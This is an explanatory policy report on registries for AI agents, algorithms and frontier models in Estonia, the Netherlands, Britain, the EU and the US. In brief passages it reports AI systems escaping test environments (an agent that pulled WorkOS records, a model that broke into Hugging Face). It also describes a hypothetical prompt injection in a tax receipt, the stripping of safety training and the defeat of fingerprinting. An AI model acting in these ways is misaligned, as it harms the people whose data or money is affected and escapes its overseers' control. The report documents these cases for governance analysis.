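Vahtras replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own. They would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and let the authorities check on whose behalf an agent was acting. She said that people already use agents to go through their email, compare phone plans and check bank balances. Some users give an agent their credit card details so it can buy a flight and pick a seat. In her view, such risks show why the state has to regulate agents.

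This is a good argument for doing something about agents, but the flight example is weak support for this particular register. A card number works for anyone who has it, and the airline may be in another country with no reason to look up an Estonian code, so the purchase would be just as risky after Mari had registered her agent. The code would help most with Estonian public services, where the state controls both the register and the system that checks it.

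Ilves published his defence in August, two months before Cybernetica's comments, to answer a different criticism. Some of the foreign press had reported that Estonia was about to give bots legal rights, and a former Estonian minister had written of the first official non-human member of society. Ilves says the plan creates no legal personhood and only extends existing arrangements for delegation.

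He is closer to Ansper than to the minister on security. His design assumes an identity that a person's software "can authenticate as and act through", so it includes the login that Cybernetica found missing from the draft. They would probably agree on what makes a good agent identity, but whether the state should start issuing numbers before deciding how agents will prove that the numbers are theirs is still an open question.

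The case for starting early is that people already let agents work through their own logins. An agent that does this has all of its owner's powers and leaves no separate trace, so even an imperfect agent code with a narrow mandate could be an improvement. But this holds only if people stop sharing their logins, which they will do only if services accept the code and it is at least as convenient. If they keep sharing them, the code would add a new risk for Estonia without removing the existing one.

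### The bill after the cabinet's approval

The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. It would amend the Public Information Act, which governs state databases, and let people register a unique agent code, as Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI*. Its stated purpose, according to Äripäev's *Government Approves Creation of Criticised Agent Code for AI Agents* (2026), is to show whether a person or an agent performed an act, and to ensure that the agent's acts are secure, verifiable and attributable to a specific person. According to Delovye Vedomosti's report on the decision, supporters call the plan a bold step and critics call it a PR stunt.

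The bill now needs three readings in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, and then the president's signature. The next parliamentary election is due on 7 March 2027, and bills lapse if the outgoing parliament does not pass them before its term ends. The government therefore has only a few months to get the bill passed, which may explain the short consultation.

Even after a quick vote, much of the system would still have to be built. RIA's €1 million project runs until April 2028. RIA still has to define how a public service can establish whom an agent represents and what the agent may do, and then test this in one complete service. People could therefore have agent codes well before they can use them for much.

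A voluntary register also cannot fully achieve the stated purpose. A service knows that software sent a request if the request carries an agent code and the agent proves that the code is its own, but a request under Mari's personal code may come from Mari or from an agent using her login. Services could start checking for signs of automation and rejecting such requests, but the register itself would not detect them.

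### What a state can do that a company cannot

Parliament can oblige every public service to recognise the same code, while a company has to persuade them one at a time. Because the state already knows who its residents are, it can also limit each person to one agent code. A company cannot easily do this, since the same customer may have accounts with several of its competitors. The limit would prevent, at least among agents that have to show a code, the situation on Moltbook, where agents vastly outnumbered the people behind them. If an official wrongly refused or cancelled a code, the owner could go to an administrative court, whereas a customer of a private registry might have only the terms of service to rely on.

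RIA gives a further reason for public control, warning that without a national system of trust, public services could come to depend on foreign companies' products or split into systems that do not work together. Chan, who argues for private operators, would leave governments the smaller job of letting others verify official identities. The Estonian state would also run the register and keep the mandates. That makes sense in Estonia, where the state already does this for people, but it would be much harder to copy in a country with no common personal code.

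The drawback is that the state would learn what tasks people give to their agents, a surveillance risk common to all such identifiers. Estonia has an unusual check on this, a data tracker that shows people which agencies have looked at their records. The tracker has been on the state portal since 2017, but agencies take part voluntarily and it covers only 22 databases. In November the cabinet approved separate amendments to the Public Information Act that would extend it to about 300, including those of the police and the Internal Security Service. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) quotes the justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, as saying that the tracker has already exposed several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. People under surveillance would be told only after the proceedings had ended. For the agent register, the tracker would be most useful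 if it also recorded each time an official looked up who was behind a code.

### What the code would leave unknown

An agent code identifies a person but gives no information about the software. This is almost the reverse of the Chinese filing number, which identifies the model's provider but not the customer. An Estonian official could find out that Mari's agent prepared her return without learning which company made the agent, which model it ran on or what instructions it had. There may not be a single model to name, because one apparent agent is often several instances running on different models, as *How to Count AIs* points out.

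For a single mistake this may not matter much, because the tax authority can ask Mari. It matters more if an update to a popular assistant makes it leave rental income out of thousands of returns. The authority would see the same error in the returns of thousands of taxpayers with agents, but the register would not connect them to one product. It would have to ask the taxpayers which assistant they had used, and some would no longer know. Responsibility would fall first on the taxpayers, not on the company that released the update.

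A valid code also would not show that an agent was behaving properly. Suppose a tenant sent Mari a receipt with hidden instructions for her agent to declare less rent. The agent would log in correctly, stay within its mandate and pass every check in the system. Only Mari could catch the error, by reading the draft before she submitted it. RIA's project also has to establish what services need to know about agents and the organisations responsible for them. The register could later include the product's name and maker, but someone would then have to keep those entries up to date.

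## Public registers of algorithms in Europe

Public algorithm registers let residents find out what software officials use on them. An Estonian agent code, by contrast, could help an official find out whose agent prepared a tax return. A register entry might describe a program that picks benefit claimants for fraud checks, or a chatbot that answers questions about parking. The public body that uses the software usually writes the entry.

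### Amsterdam and Helsinki

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first of these registers in September 2020, using software from the Finnish company Saidot. No law required them to. Amsterdam began with three systems, which checked parked cars for unpaid fees, sorted complaints about litter and broken street lights, and flagged possible illegal holiday rentals. Helsinki began with five, mostly chatbots. The entries covered what data a system used, how it processed that data, who supervised it, and what the city had done about discrimination and other risks. Residents could also send comments.

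The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the two registers in an editorial. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) replied that the registers encourage "ethics theater". They object that a tidy list makes AI look like an ordinary municipal service and removes it from its political context. An entry can explain in detail how a city uses a system without addressing whether the city should use it at all. Their commentary draws on fieldwork about automated welfare systems and offers no data on who reads the registers.

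The first entries gave this criticism some support, since they included a parking chatbot, which is much less contentious than a program that decides whose welfare payments to investigate. Amsterdam has published more since then, and had 69 entries in the Dutch national register by June 2026. More entries mean fewer omissions, but they do little to answer the political objection unless they appear early enough for the city council to reject a system. The national register accepts entries for systems still in development, which would give a council that chance.

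### The Dutch national register

The Dutch national algorithm register grew out of a scandal in which the benefits arm of the tax authority, for years, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. One of its risk models treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Parliament asked for a register in 2021, and the government opened one in December 2022 with 109 entries. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024), an article for local officials, counted 291 entries by February 2024. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 513 participating organisations and 1,450 entries on 5 June 2026, about 40% more entries than in July 2025.

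One entry in the Algorithm Register describes a decision tree used by the health inspectorate. New care providers fill in a form, and the program uses their answers to suggest which providers the inspectors should look at first. The entry classifies the algorithm as "impactful" and in use, and lists a data protection impact assessment. A care provider could learn from the entry that software had influenced the inspectors' choice, and then ask the inspectorate about its own case.

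When the register opened, no law required public bodies to publish their algorithms. In June 2026, at least 120 of the 342 Dutch municipalities still had no entries, including Maastricht and Dordrecht. Amsterdam, Utrecht, The Hague and Rotterdam had 185 entries between them. The small town of Asten had 13, while Eindhoven, one of the largest cities, had six. Eindhoven is unlikely to use fewer algorithms than Asten, so the counts probably reflect how willing a municipality is to publish more than how many algorithms it uses.

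In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending, gave the clearest measure of how many government AI systems were missing from the register. The 70 central government organisations it asked reported 433 AI systems in use or on trial, and only 5% of these were in the register. The register has grown since then, but it also lists simple decision rules that are not AI, so its growth does not show how many of the missing systems have been added.

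Pressure to fill the Dutch register has come mainly from parliament. The Dutch government acknowledged in 2025 that MPs had passed several motions about slow progress, and said that ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year. The targets were looser for the larger category of impactful algorithms. The Ministry of Infrastructure told its units to publish at least one in 2025 and the rest by 2026, so a unit could meet the first target by choosing the algorithm least likely to draw criticism.

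The Dutch Ministry of Finance reported in 2025 that the tax authority had 84 impactful algorithms and no high-risk AI systems. The tax authority had dealt with 39 of the 84, partly by grouping them, and had published 35 entries. The benefits agency, which had been at the centre of the scandal, would follow in 2026, after the rest of the ministry. The Ministry of Social Affairs said that UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits, had four impactful algorithms and was still taking stock of its software.

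Which algorithms a register covers depends heavily on how it categorises them. A register limited to high-risk AI could leave out most of the tax authority's 84 algorithms, even though some of them affect what people pay.

### The British standard

The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. The standard includes a template for describing a tool and a website for the completed records. Each record starts with a short summary for the general public, followed by a longer part that names the responsible team and any outside supplier and describes the tool's role in decisions, data, risks and safeguards. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* adds that the records describe what trained staff do when a tool speeds up decisions.

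The standard was voluntary at first, and few bodies used it. In February 2024, ministers announced that central departments would have to publish records, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. In a March 2025 report on the government's use of AI, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress and counted only 33 records as of January.

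The government then set a target for departments to publish all their identified tools by the end of 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that departments met the target and that the number of published tools had reached 125 by April 2026. The target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025. It left out the public bodies attached to those departments, although the duty to publish now extends to them. Local councils and police forces are encouraged to publish but are not required to. Any public body may withhold information that could endanger people, hamper law enforcement, harm commercial interests or help someone game the system.

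The number of records rose nearly fourfold in 15 months once there was a duty with a deadline, much faster than it had through encouragement alone. But the government measured its success against a list that departments drew up, and Britain had no equivalent of the Dutch audit to show what they had overlooked.

Estonia has translated and tested the British template, so Estonian residents may eventually be able to look up the state's software and register their own agents.

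### Who uses the entries

Nieuwenhuizen (2025) found in *Algorithm Registers* that public organisations disclose information selectively, and that campaign groups and oversight authorities, the groups most likely to need the registers, do not currently find them useful. She concluded that a register is not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but can be "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the organisation that fills it in. For example, an official who reaches the field for an impact assessment may discover that nobody has made one. Nieuwenhuizen describes this disciplining effect as potential, so it is a reasonable hypothesis rather than a measured reduction in harm.

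Some of the best-known investigations of government algorithms relied on sources other than registers. *The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper, describes Rotterdam as an early adopter of algorithm registers. When journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED examined the city's welfare fraud model in 2023, they used its code and training data, which they had sought through freedom of information requests. They found that the model gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch. In Britain, the charity Public Law Project used the same kind of request to obtain an internal assessment of a model for detecting benefit fraud. The assessment showed that the model selected people for investigation at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality.

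A register entry would not have contained these findings, because the body that wrote it either did not know about the bias or did not want to publish it. But journalists cannot request the code of a model they don't know exists, and a register can give them the model's name, the responsible department and the supplier. *The map is not the territory* therefore proposes treating registers as gateways to further information.

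Organisations outside government can also run registers. GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), an overview by an intergovernmental partnership on AI, includes repositories published by universities, civil society groups and private organisations. The Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile runs one, which features in a companion report by Arriagada and Garrido (2024). A university can list a system that a ministry would prefer to leave out, but it relies on public documents and on officials who answer its questions, because it cannot oblige the ministry to describe the system.

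### The EU database for high-risk AI

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds a register that covers private suppliers as well as governments. The register is for "high-risk" systems in areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. The Act has separate procedures for notifying regulators about the largest models and for reporting serious incidents.

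The registration duty is in the European Commission's *Article 49*, and the European Commission's *Annex VIII* sets out what each party has to file.

| Who registers | What they file | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier of a high-risk system | Contact details, name and purpose of the system, a brief account of its data and logic, its status, any certificate, the countries where it is available, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use | Everyone |
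| A supplier that says its system in a listed area is not high-risk | Contact details, name, purpose, status and the exemption it relies on | Everyone |
| A public body that uses a high-risk system | Contact details, a link to the supplier's entry, and summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection | Everyone |
| Suppliers and public users in policing, migration and border control | A shortened version of the above | The Commission and certain national authorities |
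| Suppliers and public users in critical infrastructure | Whatever the national registration requires | Depends on the country |

The link between a public body's use of a program and the company's product is useful. A resident could follow it from a city's entry for a welfare program to the company that made the program. If one city found a fault, officials elsewhere could use the same links to find other public bodies with that program.

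The duty to register the use of a system covers only the public sector. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system does not have to register, and neither does an employer that buys software to sort job applications. A recital of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows them to register voluntarily. A rejected applicant may therefore find the software in the database without finding out which employers use it.

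The European Commission runs the database under *Article 71*, which requires most of it to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Suppliers and public bodies enter their own data. The article does not require the Commission to check entries before they appear.

For policing, migration and border control, even the authorities with access get less information. The supplier does not have to describe the system's data and logic or upload the instructions for use. A police force that uses the system leaves out both impact assessments. A supplier that declares a police system not high-risk does not have to name the exemption it relies on. Secrecy serves a purpose here, since a smuggler could exploit details of how border guards choose whom to search. But a mistake by one of these systems can lead to an arrest or a deportation, and the public would not be able to find out that the system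 exists.

### Systems that their makers say are not high-risk

A system in a listed area can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or improving work that a human has already finished. Software that sorts benefit applications into folders by topic might qualify. A program that scores claimants on their personal circumstances would not, because the Act always treats such profiling as high-risk in these areas. The supplier decides whether its own system is exempt, and must still register a system it considers exempt.

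The Commission tried to abolish that duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators warned of a loophole. Without a public entry, a supplier could exempt itself without outsiders knowing there was a decision to challenge. Parliament and the member states kept the duty but shortened the form, as the law firm Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* also describes.

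The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), deletes the fields for a short summary of why the system was not high-risk and for the countries where it was available. The supplier still has to name the exemption. It must also keep its full assessment on file, and national authorities can ask to see it.

Deleting the two fields saves suppliers little work, because they have to write the assessment anyway, and it makes the list less useful for choosing what to check. An authority that sees "narrow procedural task" beside a hundred products cannot tell which claims are doubtful without requesting the documents, and a journalist has no equivalent right to request them. Still, keeping the entries matters more than losing the two fields, because a regulator looking for false exemptions would naturally start with a list of self-declared ones.

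### When the database will open

The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in the listed areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

The postponement covers three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration duty in Article 49 is in another section of that chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, notes that companies might therefore already have to register. It seems more natural to read the Act as not yet requiring registration, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in one of the postponed sections, and the duty has little to apply to without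 them.

Companies have nowhere to register yet. Henning reported in July 2026 that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027. The Commission does have a website, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, but it appears to be a test version. It is labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept", although its text describes the site as official and as offering "a comprehensive view" of AI systems deployed across the EU.

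The real database will be far from complete when it opens. Besides the private users, it will lack many older systems, because the Act exempts those on the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly. If one unit of a model is sold before that date, later units of the same model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky, who warned that the delays give companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early. The incentive is real but may not last long for products built on current AI models, because developers replace those models several times a year. The number of these products that eventually have to register will depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change of design.

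### Deterrence and the appearance of oversight

Supporters of registers expect officials to behave better if they have to explain a system in public, and expect journalists and courts to catch those who don't. Critics expect officials to write flattering entries about harmless systems, producing a website that reassures people without giving them any control. The Dutch and British experience partly fits both views, because the registers grew under political pressure but their intended users mostly looked for information elsewhere.

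Much of the disagreement is about what happens when a system is missing from a register. Readers of the Dutch and British registers cannot tell an unlisted system from one that does not exist, and the body that failed to list it can keep using it. Outsiders learned that 95% of the Dutch central government's AI systems were missing only because the Court of Audit asked the organisations. Regular audits of this kind would do more than longer entries to prevent registers from giving only the appearance of oversight, because they would cover the systems that officials have most reason to leave out.

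The EU database will have stronger consequences. From December 2027, a public body that finds a high-risk system missing from the database must not use it, and a supplier that fails to register one risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Companies that sell to governments could lose customers if they don't register, an incentive Dutch municipalities have never had. But the sanctions are for missing entries, and a vague entry satisfies the buyer's check as well as a precise one. National authorities have to check whether entries are accurate, and some of those authorities did not yet exist when the Omnibus passed.

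Courts need more information than any of these registers contain. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data from many agencies to look for benefit fraud. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, and the judges held that they could not check whether the intrusion on privacy was justified. A register entry describing SyRI's purpose could have helped claimants discover the system sooner, but it would not have let the judges make that check, and the claimants would still have had to go to court over the secrecy.

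A resident who receives a letter from the welfare office may learn from the register that the city uses a scoring program, but not whether the program picked her. The AI Act will close part of this gap by requiring those who use high-risk systems for decisions about people to inform the people concerned. If the city replaced the program with an AI agent, the register entry would lead her to the right department, but the department would still have to search its own logs for the session that handled her case.

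## Registering the largest AI models

The European registers record uses of AI, such as a welfare office's scoring program. A registry of large models would instead record the few general-purpose models on which thousands of such programs and agents run. Its operator would keep a short list of the companies that train these models and get some information about each model before its public release.

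### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) wrote that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. They proposed national registries for models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would confidentially tell a secure government office each model's size, training methods, training data and capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. In the United States, the office could belong to the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. A developer that lied or left things out could lose its registration, and nobody could lawfully deploy or use an unregistered model.

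All three contributed to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a fuller design. A developer would register a model before giving the public access to it. The entry would include the company's legal name and emergency contacts, the model's size and general architecture, the amount and sources of its training data, the computing power used, the security around the model, and whether outsiders can download it. The developer would also report the results of any safety tests it had run, but the registry would not require particular tests because, according to the paper, existing ones are too immature.

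They considered requiring registration during development, since a model can escape control in testing or be stolen before release. But they decided this would need far more government capacity and burden companies with paperwork for models that never reach the public.

New versions complicate any registry of models. GPT-3 began as eight models and grew to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a family, represented by its most capable members, and add minor versions by name only. A version would need a full new entry if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by, for example, 20% in size, training data or computing power. Developers would also have to confirm or correct every entry twice a year, which might prevent the stale entries found in China's filing system.

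The main penalty for not filing would be lost sales. Businesses that use a large model would have to check that it was registered, much as banks must check their customers' identities, and would face fines if they didn't. The developer could also have to pay a percentage of its annual turnover. A public website would confirm whether a model was registered but reveal nothing else about it.

McKernon and colleagues want a government agency to run the registry itself. They warn against outsourcing it, citing the credit ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's certification of parts of its own aircraft. They also expect officials to learn about AI by running the registry themselves.

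### What governments have required

The United States briefly had something close to a registry of the largest models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe their training plans, say who owned the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), explain how they protected those weights, and share the results of tests in which staff tried to make the model misbehave. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. McKernon and colleagues wrote that no model met the general threshold at the time.

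The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had not passed a law to keep the reporting duty in force.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider does this by emailing the Commission's AI Office, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The provider can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission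 can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The duty to notify extends to open-source models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It does not specify what an entry should contain, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published the list. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI content, but no list of models. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of models were available in the EU, just after its spokesman had said it could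 order the recall of a model in extreme cases.

The Commission does know which providers to ask for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

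Unreleased models are a gap in this system. Most of the duties begin when a provider puts a model on the EU market, and the Act's definition excludes models used only for research and development before then. *When "Unreleased AI Models" Enter the Law's View* (Zhang, 2026) therefore questions whether those duties covered the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. The duty to notify seems to start earlier, since the Commission's FAQ applies it to a provider "developing" such a model. So the AI Office might know about a model before it could enforce the safety rules against it.

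Several US states have set rules for AI developers. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act lists development among the activities it covers, according to Zhang, although its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

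New York's law adds something closer to a registry. From 1 January 2027, no developer above both thresholds may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement must give the developer's names, addresses and three contacts. A private company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if its details change materially or ownership of the model changes.

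A new office in the state's financial regulator will run the system and publish a list of the developers that have filed. The regulator will charge large developers the cost of administering the law. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of any covered company's revenue.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | What the authority receives | What the public can see |
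|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, revoked | 10²⁶ | Training plans, security measures, test results | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice of the model, and documents on request | A list of models, if the Commission has published it |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Summaries of risks from internal use | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The same summaries, plus the developer's identity, owners and contacts | The same documents, plus a list of developers |

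Congress could still override the state laws, though an executive order cannot repeal them. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, according to the law firm Jones Walker. New York kept its law but weakened it with amendments completed in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier text that required large developers to pay for an annual independent audit, a requirement the final text does not include.

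At the federal level, developers voluntarily submit models for testing and can stop at any time. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way, argues for compulsory vetting before release. Such vetting would go well beyond a registry, because the government would examine the model as well as record it.

### What the compute threshold catches

A regulator can estimate the computing power used to train a model from two numbers, its parameters (another name for the weights) and the tokens, or word fragments, in its training data:

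training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

The developer of the example model would have to notify the European Commission but would not have to file in New York for this model. Trained on the same data, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to pass 10²⁶ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is about the same size as the example model.

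Compute is attractive as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training begins, before anyone can test what the model can do. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because reaching 10²⁵ operations cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

But compute is only a proxy for capability, and developers keep getting more capability from each operation. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost.

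The formula also leaves out later training. Developers now put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. New York counts this towards its threshold, along with fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data). An outsider who knows only a model's size and training data could therefore estimate that the model is well below the threshold when it is above it. Even a correct figure would not cover what happens after training. A model can do better on a hard problem if it has longer to work, and an agent that can make payments is more dangerous than the same model in a chat window.

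McKernon and colleagues would add thresholds for data and active parameters, and a lower one of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on fields such as biology or cyberattacks. The lower threshold would cover some specialised models, but the general ones are high enough that the 400-billion-parameter model would fall below all of them. McKernon and colleagues chose the figures in 2024 to exclude existing models and expected governments to revise them continually. The Commission can also update its threshold.

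*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating large developers, whatever models they build, instead of regulating individual models. New York's list of companies partly follows this approach. Regulators don't have to decide when an update becomes a new model, and a company stays on the list when it releases a smaller, more efficient one. However, a small company with an unusually capable model would not be covered, and someone who found a harmful model online could not look it up in a list of companies.

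### Whether the model in use is the registered one

A business that has to use registered models needs a way to identify the model it is using. The simplest check is a hash of the weights. The developer files the hash, and anyone with a copy of the weights can recompute it and compare the two to check whether the copy is exact.

A mismatch is much less informative than a match. Fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a completely different hash. So does rounding the weights to make the model cheaper to run, which may barely affect its answers. Most customers also can't compute a hash, because they send requests to a company's server and never have the file. The certificate that McKernon and colleagues would give to registered developers could prove that a company had registered a model, but not that the model produced a particular answer.

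Fingerprinting instead identifies a model by traits that it keeps when someone modifies it. A developer can train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then ask a suspected copy that question. An investigator without a secret question can ask the suspected copy and known models the same ordinary questions and compare their answers.

In 2024, Pasquini and colleagues reported that their tool LLMmap could tell 42 versions of language models apart with more than 95% accuracy after only eight questions. That would be accurate enough to choose which services to investigate, but not to fine them. At a 5% error rate, a regulator checking 2,000 honest services would wrongly accuse 100. The tool also needs examples from a model before it can recognise it, so it might not identify an unregistered model that is new.

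A useful test for a registry is to compare a service's answers with those of the model it claims to run. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Those 11 services may not have swapped the model, since rounding or different settings can also change the answers. A regulator would still have to ask each company what it had changed.

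Someone who wants to hide a model can also remove or disguise its fingerprint. In 2025, Nasery and colleagues defeated all ten recent fingerprinting methods they attacked while keeping the models useful. Fingerprints are therefore better for detecting carelessness than deliberate evasion.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers, it can cut off access. Once people have downloaded the weights, there is no single point where access can be cut off, as McKernon and colleagues point out. The registry may also have no entry for the version in use. In the EU, the Commission gives only indicative criteria for when a modification produces a new model, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. The main criterion is whether the modification used more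 than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For the model in the example, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Removing a model's safety training takes far less. In 2023, researchers removed it from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for under $200. A fingerprint might correctly trace such a copy to a registered model, but the safety results in that model's registry entry would no longer apply to the copy.

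### Licensing, incumbents and leaks

Critics have reason to suspect that registration is a first step towards licensing, since the proposals describe it that way. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues called it "an important foundational step" if policymakers want licences. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they say it could support measures such as licences, restricted access to the most powerful models and compulsory off switches.

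They reply that a developer would only have to provide information, not pass a test. How much this protects developers depends on the grounds for removing a model from the register. If an agency can remove a model because it finds the disclosure "inadequate", and nobody may use an unregistered model, the agency has much the same power as a licensing authority. China's filing system grew within a few years from a form into a pre-launch review. A law could reduce the risk by limiting removal to cases of false or missing facts and giving developers a quick appeal.

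Governments can also block a model without a registry. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control order that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Third Way, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety tests. The government had not established that Fable 5 was more dangerous than other models. A registry with published grounds for removal could make such decisions more predictable, but only if officials could not bypass it with an export order.

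Another objection is that large AI companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. They have expertise that a new regulator lacks. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) observes that providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as "frontier" or safe. The 2023 article disclosed that Gillian Hadfield, who helped write both registry proposals, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Her advisory role does not make the proposals wrong, and high thresholds would place the paperwork on the largest companies first. But if the thresholds stay fixed while computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will reach them too, and a form that takes an established company's lawyers a day could take a start-up much longer.

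A regulator needs its own experts to resist this influence. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The corresponding US centre has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way considers too little to assess models reliably. New York's charge on developers is a more secure source of funding than a voluntary contribution, because a company cannot withhold it to punish the regulator.

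Information in the registry could also leak. A rival might use it to train a better model, a thief might learn where the weights are, or a criminal might learn which dangerous tasks a model performs well. Both proposals would therefore keep most of the information inside government, and neither would collect the weights. McKernon and colleagues would also collect as little information as possible, which limits the damage from any breach.

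Confidentiality also protects the registry's operator from scrutiny. If the public can learn only that a model is registered, journalists and researchers cannot tell whether its entry is accurate or whether officials ever read it. An independent auditor with access to the files could publish how many entries were late, incomplete or wrong without revealing the sensitive details.

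## The Agent Name Service and other open directories of agents

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is an open standard that ties an AI agent to a domain name and records the agent's registration in a public log. The proposed registries of large models would instead keep most of their entries inside government. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took on ANS in November 2026. Other open directories keep their records on deployers' own websites, on networks of servers or on a blockchain. Supporters say these designs leave no gatekeeper who could take control of the list.

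An incident at WorkOS, a company that sells login software, shows why people want such directories. On 30 October 2026 an intruder pulled records in bulk from one of the company's internal sales tools. According to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, the intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. WorkOS learned whose agent it was only because the researcher read the company's first notice and came forward.

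### How to register an agent

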